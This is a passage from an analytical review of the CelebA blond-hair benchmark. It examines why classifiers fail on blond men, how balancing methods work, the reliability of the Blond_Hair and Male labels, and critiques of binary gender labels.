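| Original | −1.14 | −3.88 | 2.73 | 80% | 20% |
| Balanced by hair colour | +0.60 | −2.13 | 2.73 | 96% | 59% |
| Balanced by group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92% | 92% |

Balancing by hair colour (class balancing) removes the class term, which adds 1.74 to the log-odds for both genders and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Parast and colleagues note that their class-balanced version of CelebA is still highly imbalanced across groups. But the man in the example is now classified as blond, because the evidence needed for men has fallen from 3.88 to 2.13. Class balancing can therefore correct the classification of many blond men without making a classifier any less sensitive to gender, which may be why it scored nearly as well as group balancing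 when Idrissi and colleagues compared them.

Class balancing also makes gender a more useful shortcut. About 65% of the women in the balanced data are blond, so gender alone now justifies the answer "blond" for a woman. A classifier that used only gender would be right on 71% of the balanced images, compared with 50% for one that gave the same answer for everyone.

Group balancing removes the gap. Liu, Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022). To maximise the average of the group accuracies, one subtracts the logarithm of each group's share of the data from the ordinary classifier's score for the matching answer. For a man, this raises the score for "blond" relative to "not blond" by 3.88, exactly cancelling the prior. The simple form of the result assumes the photograph shows the attribute unambiguously. It also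 describes the best possible classifier, which a network trained on limited data may not match.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* attributes the benefit of subsampling to geometry rather than to background rates. Many training procedures tend towards the maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of both classes. Large groups contain more extreme examples, which can shift the boundary. Making the groups equal in size restores the symmetry between them. The success of balancing on CelebA therefore does not show that the background rate caused the original failure.

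### From failing on blond men to relying on gender

Blond hair and gender are correlated in the training data, and an ordinarily trained network does much worse on blond men than on anyone else. The standard argument concludes from these two facts that the network relies on gender. Sagawa and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, expecting a model that had learned the correlation to do poorly on groups that break it. That prediction is sound, but the poor performance does not prove that the network relied on gender.

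Both premises are true of CelebA, but the conclusion also assumes that only reliance on gender would make a network fail on blond men in this way. At least four other explanations are possible.

The network may detect hair colour well but use a cut-off that is too strict for blond men. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) argued in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* that the bias can come from the final classification step, while the earlier layers separate the groups reasonably well. In their conference slides, they report that the scores of different groups are shifted by a consistent amount, and that setting a separate cut-off for each attribute value worked about as well as changing the training. One slide gives gender as the label to predict and hair colour as the attribute, the reverse of the usual task, so it is unclear which version the CelebA result describes.

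The Bayes calculation predicts that scores will shift between men and women, so this threshold explanation includes the background rate. But a cut-off can also be too strict even if the classifier doesn't use gender. Blond hair is uncommon in the whole dataset, so an ordinary classifier needs strong evidence to answer "blond" for anyone. If men's hair gives weaker evidence, a larger share of blond men than of blond women will miss the same cut-off.

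Classifiers may also do poorly on blond men because 1,387 photographs are too few for a network to learn what they look like. In *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, Bao and Barzilay (2022) warn that a classifier can fail on new examples simply because it had too little training data or unbalanced labels, and that such failures reveal no hidden bias. Their method searches for ways to split a dataset so that a classifier fails, and they had to add constraints to exclude these trivial cases. A shortage of examples is consistent with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose network, after 50 epochs of training, was nearly perfect on the blond men it had seen but poor on new ones.

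Memorisation does not explain the errors of their strongly regularised network, which got most of the blond men wrong in the training set too. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that ERM's error on the worst CelebA group stayed above 50% at every network size, so memorisation by large networks cannot be the whole cause. The effect of size on robustness is still disputed, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes it as incompletely understood. The best evidence that the scarcity of blond men is not the only cause is that group subsampling succeeds without adding photographs of them.

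Wrong labels could also produce the pattern. If some photographs in the blond male group show light brown hair or women, a network that answers "not blond" or relies on the usual look of blond women may be counted wrong only because of the labels. Even a low rate of labelling mistakes among the 68,261 images labelled male could account for a noticeable part of a group this small.

Finally, the network may rely on a confounder that CelebA does not label, such as hair length. Long hair is more common among women and fills more of the image. A network that associated long hair with "blond" would fail on most blond men without using their gender. Balancing the data by gender does not necessarily stop a network from relying on such features. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) found that balancing CelebA changed how strongly the target label was correlated with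 other attributes. The correlation with black hair increased most, while those with baldness, bushy eyebrows and hats changed less. The paper's models also still encoded the attribute that balancing was meant to neutralise, although a network can encode a feature without using it in its answer.

The standard conclusion may still be right, and there are reasons a network might use gender more than the background rate justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, they trained a network on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied more on its colour, even if the square's colour predicted the class better. Signs of gender are spread over the face and may be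 easy to extract in the same way. But hair also covers a large area, so it is not obvious which feature is easier to extract in CelebA.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Blond men the network should miss | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender used beyond the background rate | Men with plainly blond hair as well as doubtful cases | Changing only the signs of gender reverses the answer even when the hair is clear |
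| Threshold, including the background rate | Mostly men with doubtful hair | Blond men score above other men, and a lower cut-off recovers them without retraining |
| Scarcity | Men unlike those in the training set | More photographs of blond men help, and equally small groups fail even without a correlation |
| Wrong labels | Men whose labels careful annotators would change | Relabelling the photographs removes most of the errors |
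| Hidden confounder, such as hair length | Men with short hair | Blond women with short hair fail too, and blond men with long hair do not |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. If a group is small, has ambiguous hair colours and includes some wrong labels, all three problems would lower its accuracy, and worst-group accuracy combines their effects into one number. Separating these effects requires experiments on trained networks and rechecking the labels.

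### Whether using a true rate is an error

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) would call any use of gender here a mistake. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, they describe CelebA as a perception task, in which the hair colour in the image determines the label. Gender adds nothing once the hair is known, so the best possible classifier for the training data ignores it. In the Bayes formula, the hair evidence would be so strong that the prior hardly mattered. If the hair added 10 to the log-odds of blond, a man would have a 99.8% chance of being blond, even though few men in the dataset are.

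Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on spurious correlations to the training procedure. In a simulation, they gave a linear model one input that always matched the label and another, ten times as large, that matched it in 90% of the training examples. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy fell below 40% on data where the larger input matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the larger input for most training examples and memorised random noise to fit the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that maximising the margin can produce this behaviour when the exceptions are fewer than a tenth of the data. The proof does not carry over directly to CelebA. The best guess there from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone, so the exceptions are all the blond people, who make up about 15% of the training images, more than the proof allows.

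Hermann and colleagues define error differently because the best possible classifier may use both a shortcut feature and the defining feature when the two are correlated. They measure shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. Under the assumptions above, a network trained on CelebA whose log-odds differed by 2.73 between women and men with the same hair would have no shortcut bias, while one with a difference of 5 would have a good deal.

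The disagreement depends mainly on how often hair colour in CelebA is doubtful. If the picture always determined the label, Puli and colleagues would be right and the background rate would be irrelevant. But the annotators' definition of "blond" is unknown, and dark blond hair or poor lighting must make some cases ambiguous. In those cases, a classifier that ignores gender overestimates the chance that a man is blond. A group-balanced classifier gives the man with evidence of +2.5 a 92% chance of being blond, when only 20% of such men in the original data carry the label. The test set has 7,535 non-blond men and 180 blond ones, so a classifier that wrongly called 2.4% of the non-blond men blond would produce as many false blond men as there are real ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off across their benchmarks: gains in worst-group accuracy could reduce precision, the share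 of a classifier's positive answers that are correct.

The rates of 24% and 2%, however, describe one collection of celebrity photographs, and may be wrong for other people the classifier is used on. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label, beyond what the core feature gives, during training but not in deployment. If hair colour is sometimes unclear, gender does not meet the second condition on the official CelebA test set. It is still informative there, because 20% of the women and 2.3% of the men are labelled blond. Worst-group accuracy compensates for this by serving as a proxy for accuracy in a setting where the proportions have changed.

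Another objection is that using gender to predict hair colour is unfair, even when the classifier has accurate rates of blond hair for men and women. Blond men have the highest error rate of the four groups, and a classifier that uses these rates gets some of them wrong because few other men are blond. Someone counting blond people in a large archive might accept that in return for fewer errors overall, but a person whose own photograph was described wrongly would have reason to complain.

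Using the background rate is therefore statistically justified on CelebA, but it is a weakness in a classifier meant for other populations, and the benchmark was designed to detect that weakness. Relying on gender beyond the background rate would be a mistake on CelebA too. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from a low score on blond men. They would have to measure how much a network's output changes when the signs of gender change and the hair stays the same.

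## The blond-hair label and its errors

The argument for letting a classifier use gender to predict hair colour depends on how often CelebA's photographs leave the colour unclear, and the classifier's score depends on how often the Blond_Hair label is wrong. Both frequencies depend on what counts as blond, and the dataset's creators published no definition.

### What counts as blond

Blond shades into light brown with no natural break, so annotators giving a yes-or-no label have to choose where blond ends. CelebA's separate Brown_Hair label does not settle this, because each attribute has its own yes-or-no label and a photograph can be marked as both blond and brown, or as neither. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues built a larger dataset partly from CelebA's labels and added a rule that a face could have at most one hair colour. If a face had more than one, they recorded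 all its hair colours as undefined.

For dyed hair, the label could refer to the natural colour or the colour in the picture. Visible colour is the more workable reading because a classifier has only the picture. Even then, it is unclear how to label brown hair with blond highlights or bleached hair with dark roots. White or silver hair can also be hard to tell from very pale blond.

Strong light can make brown hair look golden, and editing can change the colour further. According to *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), the same photograph often appears several times in CelebA with slightly different crops, compression or contrast. Two copies of one photograph could correctly have different labels if the label describes the picture, but not if it describes the person.

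CelebA has no value for "cannot tell", even when a hat hides the hair completely or the person is bald. Wu and colleagues added such a value when they corrected the label for a slightly open mouth. They marked 797 images "information not visible" and dropped another 166 as unusable. The examples of unusable images in their supplement include corrupted pictures, masked faces and pictures with two faces. Hair colour also has no single right answer when a picture shows two people with different hair.

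### Who applied the labels

The dataset paper attributes the labels only to a professional labelling company. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), a paper about automated beauty contests by Böhlen, Chandola and Salunkhe, gives more detail. They exchanged about a dozen e-mails with Ziwei Liu, CelebA's first author. They report that 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, labelled the images over three months.

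Later papers repeat this account. *Fairness GAN* (2018) identifies the 50 people with the labelling company, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* cites the same source and describes the annotators as a group of paid adults. All of this rests on one e-mail exchange with someone in a position to know, and the exchange does not cover the annotators' instructions. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) still says there is limited documentation of how the annotators resolved ambiguous cases and how consistently they applied the categories.

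Böhlen and colleagues thought the work was rushed. They estimated that each person labelled about 70 images an hour, assigning some 50 labels a minute, and concluded that errors were unsurprising. The pace calculated from their own figures is much slower. If 50 people divided 202,599 images among themselves over 90 eight-hour days, each labelled fewer than six images an hour, or assigned about four labels a minute. Their estimate would match these figures only if about a dozen people labelled every image, which they do not claim.

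They also noted that young Chinese workers were judging mostly Western-looking celebrities. They were concerned about the Attractive label, but the hair colour labels could be affected too. Someone who grew up where nearly everyone has black hair might call a darker shade blond than someone from a place with many blond people would. None of the audits of CelebA described below tests this.

### The audit by Wu and colleagues

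Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on the labels, two of which covered blond hair. In one of these, two annotators independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA images for all 40 attributes. They disagreed about Blond_Hair in 101 images. They disagreed about Brown_Hair in 284 and Black_Hair in 232, although *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives black hair as an example of CelebA's more objective attributes. They disagreed less often about Gray_Hair, in 37 images.

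The annotators worked from cropped images, which may have made hair harder to judge because a crop can cut off long hair. Loose definitions also caused disagreement. The annotators differed on Eyeglasses in only three images, and in all three the person had pushed the glasses up onto their head. Wu and colleagues expected more detailed definitions to reduce such disagreements.

Agreement on 90% of images is weaker evidence that a label is reliable when the label applies to few of them. Suppose each annotator called about 150 of the 1,000 images blond, close to the rate in the dataset. With 101 disagreements, they would have agreed on only about 100 blond images, so each would have rejected about a third of the images the other called blond. The paper does not give the actual counts.

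In the other experiment that covered blond hair, Wu and colleagues compared CelebA's labels on duplicate pictures. They used a face-recognition network to find very similar pictures of the same person, then checked them by hand and kept only those with the same facial appearance. This left 5,068 pairs, some of which differed in brightness or other edits. The Blond_Hair labels conflicted in 112 pairs, or 2.2%.

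A rare label produces few conflicts even when annotators assign it at random, so Wu and colleagues compared the conflicts with the number that chance would produce:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{N_{\text{differ}}}{\left(P(n\mid p)+P(p\mid n)\right)\times N_{\text{total}}}.$$

$N_{\text{differ}}$ is the number of pairs with conflicting labels, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of pairs. The term in brackets is the share of pairs that would conflict if the labels were random but positive labels were just as common. The paper describes this term as the number of pairs expected to agree, but its results follow only if it is the share expected to differ. Of the 10,136 images in the pairs, 1,606 (15.8%) had a blond label. Random labels would therefore conflict in $2 \times 0.158 \times 0.842$, or 26.7%, of the pairs, which is about 1,352. Dividing the 112 conflicting pairs by 1,352 gives 0.083,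 on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is random labelling. Brown_Hair scored 0.226 and Black_Hair 0.144.

The same counts indicate how reliable a blond label is. Both copies were labelled blond in 747 pairs and only one copy was in 112, so the labels conflicted in 13% of the pairs with at least one blond label.

### Why 10% and 2% can both be right

The two new annotators disagreed about blond hair in 10% of images, but CelebA's own labels conflicted in only 2% of duplicates. The rarity of blond hair does not explain the gap. If both annotators called 15% of the images blond, their disagreement would be about 0.40 on the scale above, nearly five times the figure for the duplicates.

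The experiments measured different things. If one annotator counts light brown hair as blond and another does not, they will disagree about every person with light brown hair, but each will give the same answer for two copies of one photograph. Labels can therefore be highly consistent across duplicates and still follow a rule that other people would reject. This would be especially likely if the same person labelled both copies, which may or may not have happened, as the company has not published its procedure.

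Duplicates are better for detecting slips, where an annotator fails to apply their own rule. If slips affected each copy independently at the same rate, a conflict rate of 2.2% would imply that about 1.1% of Blond_Hair labels were slips. Some conflicts may instead come from edits that changed the apparent hair colour.

Neither experiment measured how often the CelebA label was wrong. Wu and colleagues estimated error rates only for the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, which excluded Blond_Hair, at 89.9%. For each of the 12, two people checked at least 500 images with each value of the label and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

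For grey hair and baldness, positive labels had much higher error rates than negative ones. The checkers rejected 17% of the positive Gray_Hair labels and 3.8% of the negative ones. For Bald, they rejected 43% of the positive labels but only 0.4% of the negative ones. Wu and colleagues suspected that ambiguous definitions caused these errors. These rates do not apply to blond hair, but they show that the original labels can be inaccurate even when new annotators largely agree with each other.

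### Other checks of the label

Terhörst and colleagues had three evaluators check Blond_Hair on 50 random images with a blond label and 50 without one. The published accuracy, precision and recall were all 94%, so the evaluators rejected three of the 50 blond labels and judged three of the other 50 people to be blond. With samples this small, the true share of wrong blond labels could plausibly be between about 1% and 17%. Terhörst and colleagues advised readers to treat the figures as indicators, because they reflect three people's opinions.

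To build their larger dataset, they trained a network on CelebA's labels and had it label 3.3 million photographs from another collection, leaving a label undefined when the network was not confident enough. The evaluators agreed with all 100 of the blond and non-blond labels they checked in that dataset. This suggests that people mostly disagree about borderline hair, though the evidence is indirect because the photographs were not CelebA's.

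A later check found more errors. Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, asked LLaVA-NeXT, a model that can answer questions about pictures, a yes-or-no question about each attribute. On 1,000 random CelebA images, its answers differed from the Blond_Hair label 130 times. Two reviewers relabelled those images, and their labels matched the model's answers on 116 of them. No other attribute had such a lopsided result in the model's favour.

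If the reviewers were right, at least 11.6% of the Blond_Hair labels in the sample were wrong. But Lu and Zhong classed blond hair as a "semi-subjective" attribute and warned that the reviewers' subjectivity may have influenced the results. They also do not report how many of the 116 disputed images showed blond people without the label and how many showed non-blond people with it. The split matters for the blond male group because its test score suffers mainly from non-blond men labeled blond.

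| Comparison | Sample | Disagreements on Blond_Hair |
|---|---|---|
| Two new annotators with each other (Wu and colleagues) | 1,000 random images | 101 (10.1%) |
| CelebA's labels on two copies of a photograph (Wu and colleagues) | 5,068 pairs | 112 (2.2%) |
| CelebA's labels with three evaluators (Terhörst and colleagues) | 50 images labelled blond, 50 not | 6 (6%) |
| CelebA's labels with a vision-language model (Lu and Zhong) | 1,000 random images | 130 (13%), of which reviewers upheld 116 |

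Other work addresses CelebA's labels as a whole. In *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, Speth and Hand proposed a method for finding mislabelled images and used it to analyse the dataset. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022), Lingenfelter and colleagues estimated that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. With 40 labels per image, an error rate of only 1% per label would be enough to produce that figure if the errors were independent. They also made the stronger claim that classifiers do badly on many attributes because of poor labelling, and that CelebA may therefore be unsuitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification.

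### How a low error rate can fill a small group

None of the published figures for Blond_Hair separates men from women, so the error rate in the blond male group is unknown.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that annotators wrongly labelled 0.5% of non-blond men as blond. The test set has 7,535 images of non-blond men, so about 38 wrong images would be among the 180 in the blond male group:

$$\frac{0.005 \times 7{,}535}{180} \approx 0.21.$$

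A perfect judge of hair colour would disagree with those 38 labels and score about 79% on the group. The training group of 1,387 would contain about 330 mislabelled images, and the validation group of 182 would contain about 41.

The same error rate would hardly affect the score on blond women. If annotators had wrongly labelled 0.5% of non-blond women as blond, about 49 of the 2,480 test images in the blond female group would be mislabelled, and the perfect judge could still score 98%. Labelling blond men as non-blond would also matter less. If annotators had done this to one blond man in ten, about 20 of the 7,535 test images in the non-blond male group would be mislabelled, which would lower the perfect judge's score on that group by less than 0.3 points.

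The 0.5% figure is invented, though it is less than half the slip rate that the duplicates suggest. Published scores roughly limit how many of the errors can be obvious. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 91.0% as its highest worst-group accuracy for CelebA, for a method called PDE. To score that, a classifier must classify as blond at least 91% of the 180 test images labelled as blond men, and no more than 9% of the non-blond men. If some of the 180 showed men with hair as dark as a typical non-blond man's, it would get most of those wrong. Even if it classified every real blond man correctly, it could reach 91% only if there were no more than about 18 such images, which is 0.24% of the number of non-blond men.

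There could be many more wrong labels on men with light brown hair, because a network can learn which shades the annotators tended to call blond. Something similar happened with the open-mouth label, for which Wu and colleagues estimated that about 21% of the negative values were wrong. Networks trained on the original labels scored about 94% on the original test labels, but only 85% to 86% after the researchers corrected the test labels. The networks had learned the annotators' errors along with the concept. If the same happened with blond hair, a classifier could outscore the perfect judge by reproducing the annotators' habits.

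Checking the labels of the blond male group would not take long. The group has 1,749 images across the training, validation and test sets, so three judgements per image would total about 5,200, a third of the number that Terhörst and colleagues collected. Finding the blond men whom the annotators missed would take more work, because someone would have to search nearly 83,000 images of men without the label.

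### What happens when training gives wrong labels more weight

Methods such as Just Train Twice give more weight to training images that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. But if a dark-haired man is labelled blond, an ordinary classifier will probably disagree with the label, and this also counts as an error. The error list in Just Train Twice included nearly all the training images labelled as blond men, so it probably included most of the mislabelled ones, if there were any.

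Methods that use group labels avoid the error list but still give extra weight to every image in the blond male group, including the mislabelled ones. In the hypothetical example, the roughly 330 mislabelled images make up 0.2% of the training data. Group balancing gives the blond male group a quarter of the total weight, and about a quarter of its images are mislabelled, so those images get about 6% of the total. Group DRO could give them even more, because wrong labels keep a group's loss high unless the network memorises them.

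The classifier might still get men with clearly dark hair right, because even after balancing, about four fifths of the weight on non-blond men in this example would be on correctly labeled images. Borderline hair is a bigger problem. The training set has 48 non-blond men for every blond man, and group balancing cancels that ratio. Suppose annotators labeled one in 30 men with a certain shade of light brown hair as blond. After balancing, the images labeled blond would outweigh the others by about five to three, and the classifier should predict "blond" for every man with that shade. It may score well for doing so, because the same annotators produced the test labels. Part of a method's gain on the blond male group could therefore come from a looser standard for blond hair on men.

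Jo and colleagues studied wrong labels by adding more of them, flipping each training label in either direction with a fixed probability. They then measured worst-group accuracy on the test set. AFR, a last-layer method from Qiu and colleagues, gives more weight to photographs that are hard to classify. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. Jo and colleagues proposed the third method, POTER.

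| Method | No added errors | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

With 10% of the labels flipped, group DRO lost 22 points and AFR lost 11. The group sizes may explain these losses. About 6,700 non-blond men in the training set would gain a blond label, and about 1,250 of the original blond men would keep theirs. About five in six images labelled blond and male would then be mislabelled, even if CelebA's original labels were perfect. If group DRO formed its groups from the altered labels, it was concentrating on a group of mostly mislabelled images.

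These results show that extra weight can magnify label errors, but not how much the existing errors in CelebA matter. Flipping 10% of the labels mislabels non-blond men at 20 times the rate assumed in the hypothetical example. Jo and colleagues also ran a test with errors only in the blond male group, but they changed blond men to "not blond", which shrinks the group without adding any non-blond men to it. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's score fell from 79.4% to 63.7%, while POTER still scored 84.8% at 60%. A blond man's nearest neighbours are little help in correcting his label if most of their labels are wrong too.

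POTER chooses its weights without using the classifier's errors. It starts from a reference set of validation images in which the rare groups count for more. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features, and the method works out the cheapest way to move the weight of the training images onto the reference images. Moving weight between two images costs the squared distance between their features, and moves between images with different labels are forbidden. The solution gives each training image a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. The weight of the image is then

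$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. An ordinary classifier is then trained once with these weights.

A mislabelled image should get a low weight because its features are far from those of the reference images that share its label. Jo and colleagues illustrate this with Waterbirds. Whether this happens on CelebA depends on how strongly the pretrained features reflect hair colour. If they reflect it weakly, a dark-haired man labelled blond may resemble the blond men in the reference set.

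POTER also relies on correct validation labels, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on a representative validation set. In the hypothetical example, 41 of the 182 validation images labelled as blond men would show men with other hair colours. POTER would then give more weight to training images that resemble those men and carry the same wrong label.

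## The male label as a record of gender

The blond male group depends on the Male label as much as on Blond_Hair. Male is the more consistent of the two, but its meaning is less clear. Annotators chose between two answers, so the label is a stranger's judgement of how a person looked in one photograph. Annotators who recognised a celebrity may also have used what they knew about that person, and the data doesn't show when this happened.

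A "no" under Male may mean that the annotator saw a woman, saw someone who seemed to be neither a man nor a woman, or couldn't tell. Papers on the hair-colour task usually describe all of these images as female, although nobody asked the annotators whether the person was female.

### Sex, identity, expression and perception

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, distinguish sex, gender and gender expression, and argue that software for recognising gender routinely confuses them. Such software and CelebA's annotators both assign a fourth attribute, perceived gender, which is the gender an onlooker infers.

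| Concept | What it refers to | What would settle it | What a photograph can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Bodily characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs | Medical evidence | A few traits that are correlated with sex, such as jaw shape |
| Gender identity | A person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither | The person's own account | Nothing directly |
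| Gender expression | Behaviour and appearance that a culture associates with a gender | Observation, with knowledge of the culture | Hair, make-up and clothing at one moment |
| Perceived gender | An onlooker's conclusion | The onlooker's answer | Everything the onlooker used, if they saw only the picture |

For most people the four agree, but they differ for a trans man whom strangers take for a woman, and for a woman whom strangers take for a man because she has short hair and no make-up. A single yes-or-no label cannot record all four for these people. Even sex alone does not always fit such a label, because intersex people have characteristics that do not fully match either male or female.

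The Male label is direct evidence only for the last row of the table. It is indirect evidence for the other three rows, and that evidence is weakest for people whose appearance differs from what others expect. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in a footnote to *Attention IoU*, writing that the label assumes a link between how people present themselves and how they identify, and that the standards behind it are unclear.

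### How consistent the label is

In an audit of 1,000 images, Wu and colleagues found that two new annotators disagreed 23 times about Male and 101 times about Blond_Hair. Only six of the 40 attributes produced fewer disagreements than Male. CelebA's own Male labels conflicted in 12 of the 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures. Random labels with the same share of "yes" answers would have conflicted in about 2,500 pairs, so Male has an inconsistency score of 0.005, the lowest of any attribute, compared with 0.083 for Blond_Hair.

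Wu and colleagues also estimated how often the Male labels were wrong. Two people checked 500 images labelled male and 563 labelled not male, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They rejected 21 of the "male" labels (4.2%) and one of the "not male" labels (0.18%). An "error" here means that the two checkers disagreed with the label, and neither had asked the person in the picture. The checkers also judged tightly cropped faces, while the original annotators may have seen clothing and longer hair outside the crop.

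An error rate of 4.2% would have little effect on the male images as a whole but could have a large effect on the blond ones, because blond labels are twelve times as common among images labelled female as among those labelled male. The training set has 68,261 images labelled male, so about 2,870 of them would show people whom the checkers took for women. If those 2,870 were blond as often as the images labelled female, about 690 of them would be in the blond male group, which has only 1,387 training images. The same calculation for the test set gives 66 of the 180 blond male images.

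The real number is probably lower, because women whom annotators mistake for men may more often have short or covered hair. It is also uncertain because the sample of 500 is compatible with an error rate from about 3% to 6%. Published scores give a rough upper limit. The ordinary classifier that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one epoch classified only 45 of the 180 test photographs correctly. If it recognised blond women as well as the ordinary classifier in *Just Train Twice*, which recognised 89% of them, at most about 50 of the 180 could show women with plainly blond hair. Wu and colleagues do not report the hair colour of the images they rejected, so the figure remains a guess.

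Blond women labelled male would raise the score of a classifier that simply predicts blond for women, because its correct predictions for them would count as successes on blond men. Wrong Blond_Hair labels have the opposite effect, since a non-blond man labelled blond lowers the score of a classifier that judges hair colour correctly. Training methods that give extra weight to the blond male group would also give it to the mislabelled women.

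### What agreement between annotators can prove

The audit shows that the Male label is reliable, meaning that repeated labeling gives consistent results. This does not establish its validity, the extent to which it measures what it is named for. Two annotators who both take short hair and a bare face as signs of a man will both label a woman with those features as male. Adding annotators with the same habits would raise the agreement without correcting the mistake.

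Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, found researchers treating reliability as if it were validity. Keyes examined 12 papers from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, that used software to guess people's gender from photographs. Most used commercial products, and two used systems the researchers had built themselves. One paper defended its method by reporting that the software's average confidence in its gender guesses was 95%. This figure measures how confidently the software applied its own categories, not whether those categories fitted the people.

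Another paper in Keyes's sample compared the software's classifications with how Twitter users described themselves. Of 2,433 users whose profiles included a word such as "wife" or "mom", the software classified 82% as female. Of 2,033 whose profiles included a word such as "husband" or "dude", it classified 86% as male. Some mismatches may have come from profile pictures of somebody else. The test still allowed only two genders, but it did use evidence from the people themselves. CelebA contains no self-descriptions, so its labels cannot be checked even in this way.

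The agreement is stronger support for the label if it is meant only to record perceived gender. The original annotators were young adults in mainland China, and Wu and colleagues' checkers upheld nearly all of their answers. This is reasonable evidence that many onlookers would reach the same conclusions from the same pictures.

### The case against binary gender labels

Keyes's wider criticism is of automatic gender recognition, which is software that assigns a gender to people from their pictures. It starts with how the field defines gender. Keyes read 58 papers on the subject, published between 1995 and 2017 in leading pattern-recognition journals and conferences, and checked each for three assumptions:

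- Gender has exactly two values. 94.8% of the papers relied on this.
- A person's gender cannot change. 72.4% relied on this, and most of the others did not discuss the matter.
- Gender can be read from the body. 60.3% relied on this, rising to 82.1% among papers whose main subject was gender.

All three assumptions are false for some people. Non-binary people do not fit the first. The second and third tie gender permanently to the body, which rules out a trans person's gender. Software built on these assumptions will therefore make more errors on trans people than on others, and it cannot classify non-binary people correctly.

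A test published in 2019 by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and co-authors supports this step. They ran four commercial services on photographs that people had posted on Instagram with hashtags for their own gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that the services correctly classified, on average, 98.3% of the women, 97.6% of the men, 87.3% of the trans women and 70.5% of the trans men. None of the services could classify anyone as non-binary.

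Keyes then argues that the errors do harm. Some papers proposed software that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom, which could expose a trans person to questioning, expulsion or a call to the police. Others proposed billboards that would show dresses to women and cars to men, so a trans man might see an advertisement change to dresses as he approached. Keyes argues that errors are discriminatory when they fall mainly on one group that already meets the same treatment elsewhere, even if every algorithm makes some errors and the group is a small part of the population.

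This part of the argument would lose force if the software became accurate. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) summarises research in which trans and gender non-conforming people said that such systems harm them by gendering them involuntarily. That objection would still apply to accurate software, because people would not have asked it to guess their gender.

The criticism also applies to datasets because they determine what software can learn. For this reason, *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, examines how image databases define race and gender. CelebA's Male label plainly reflects the first of Keyes's three assumptions, that gender is binary. It reflects the second, that gender is immutable, only weakly, since the label belongs to a photograph and two pictures of one person can have different values. Whether it reflects the third, that gender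 is physiological, is unknown, because the annotators may have judged by jaws and beards or by hair and make-up.

These harms apply less directly to a hair-colour classifier, which does not predict gender and so cannot misgender the people it is used on. But the same label can be used to train software that predicts gender, and "Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild", which introduced CelebA, reports accuracy on Male alongside the other attributes. A benchmark with only two genders also cannot measure how a classifier performs on people who belong to neither.

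### Why fairness research keeps a gender label

Researchers who use these labels can reply with good reason that nobody can detect unequal error rates without dividing people into groups. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, had to sort their classifier's results by the Male label to see its failure on blond men. Critics of gender recognition rely on the same kind of evidence. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, who needed labels for gender and skin type to find that commercial gender classifiers were wrong about up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of light-skinned men.

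Hiding gender from the software does not remove the need for labels either. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues examined a method meant to delete signs of gender from everyday photographs. About 77% of what it deleted was background, some of which would be useful for recognising objects. They recommend instead measuring accuracy separately for each group, which requires labels, and say they do not condone automatic gender recognition in practice.

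Perceived gender may be the best label for testing hair-colour classifiers, because a classifier receives only a picture and can respond to how a person looks but not to how they identify. A low score on the images labelled blond and male then means that the classifier does badly on people whom onlookers see as blond men. It does not support a conclusion about men in general, and still less one about trans men.

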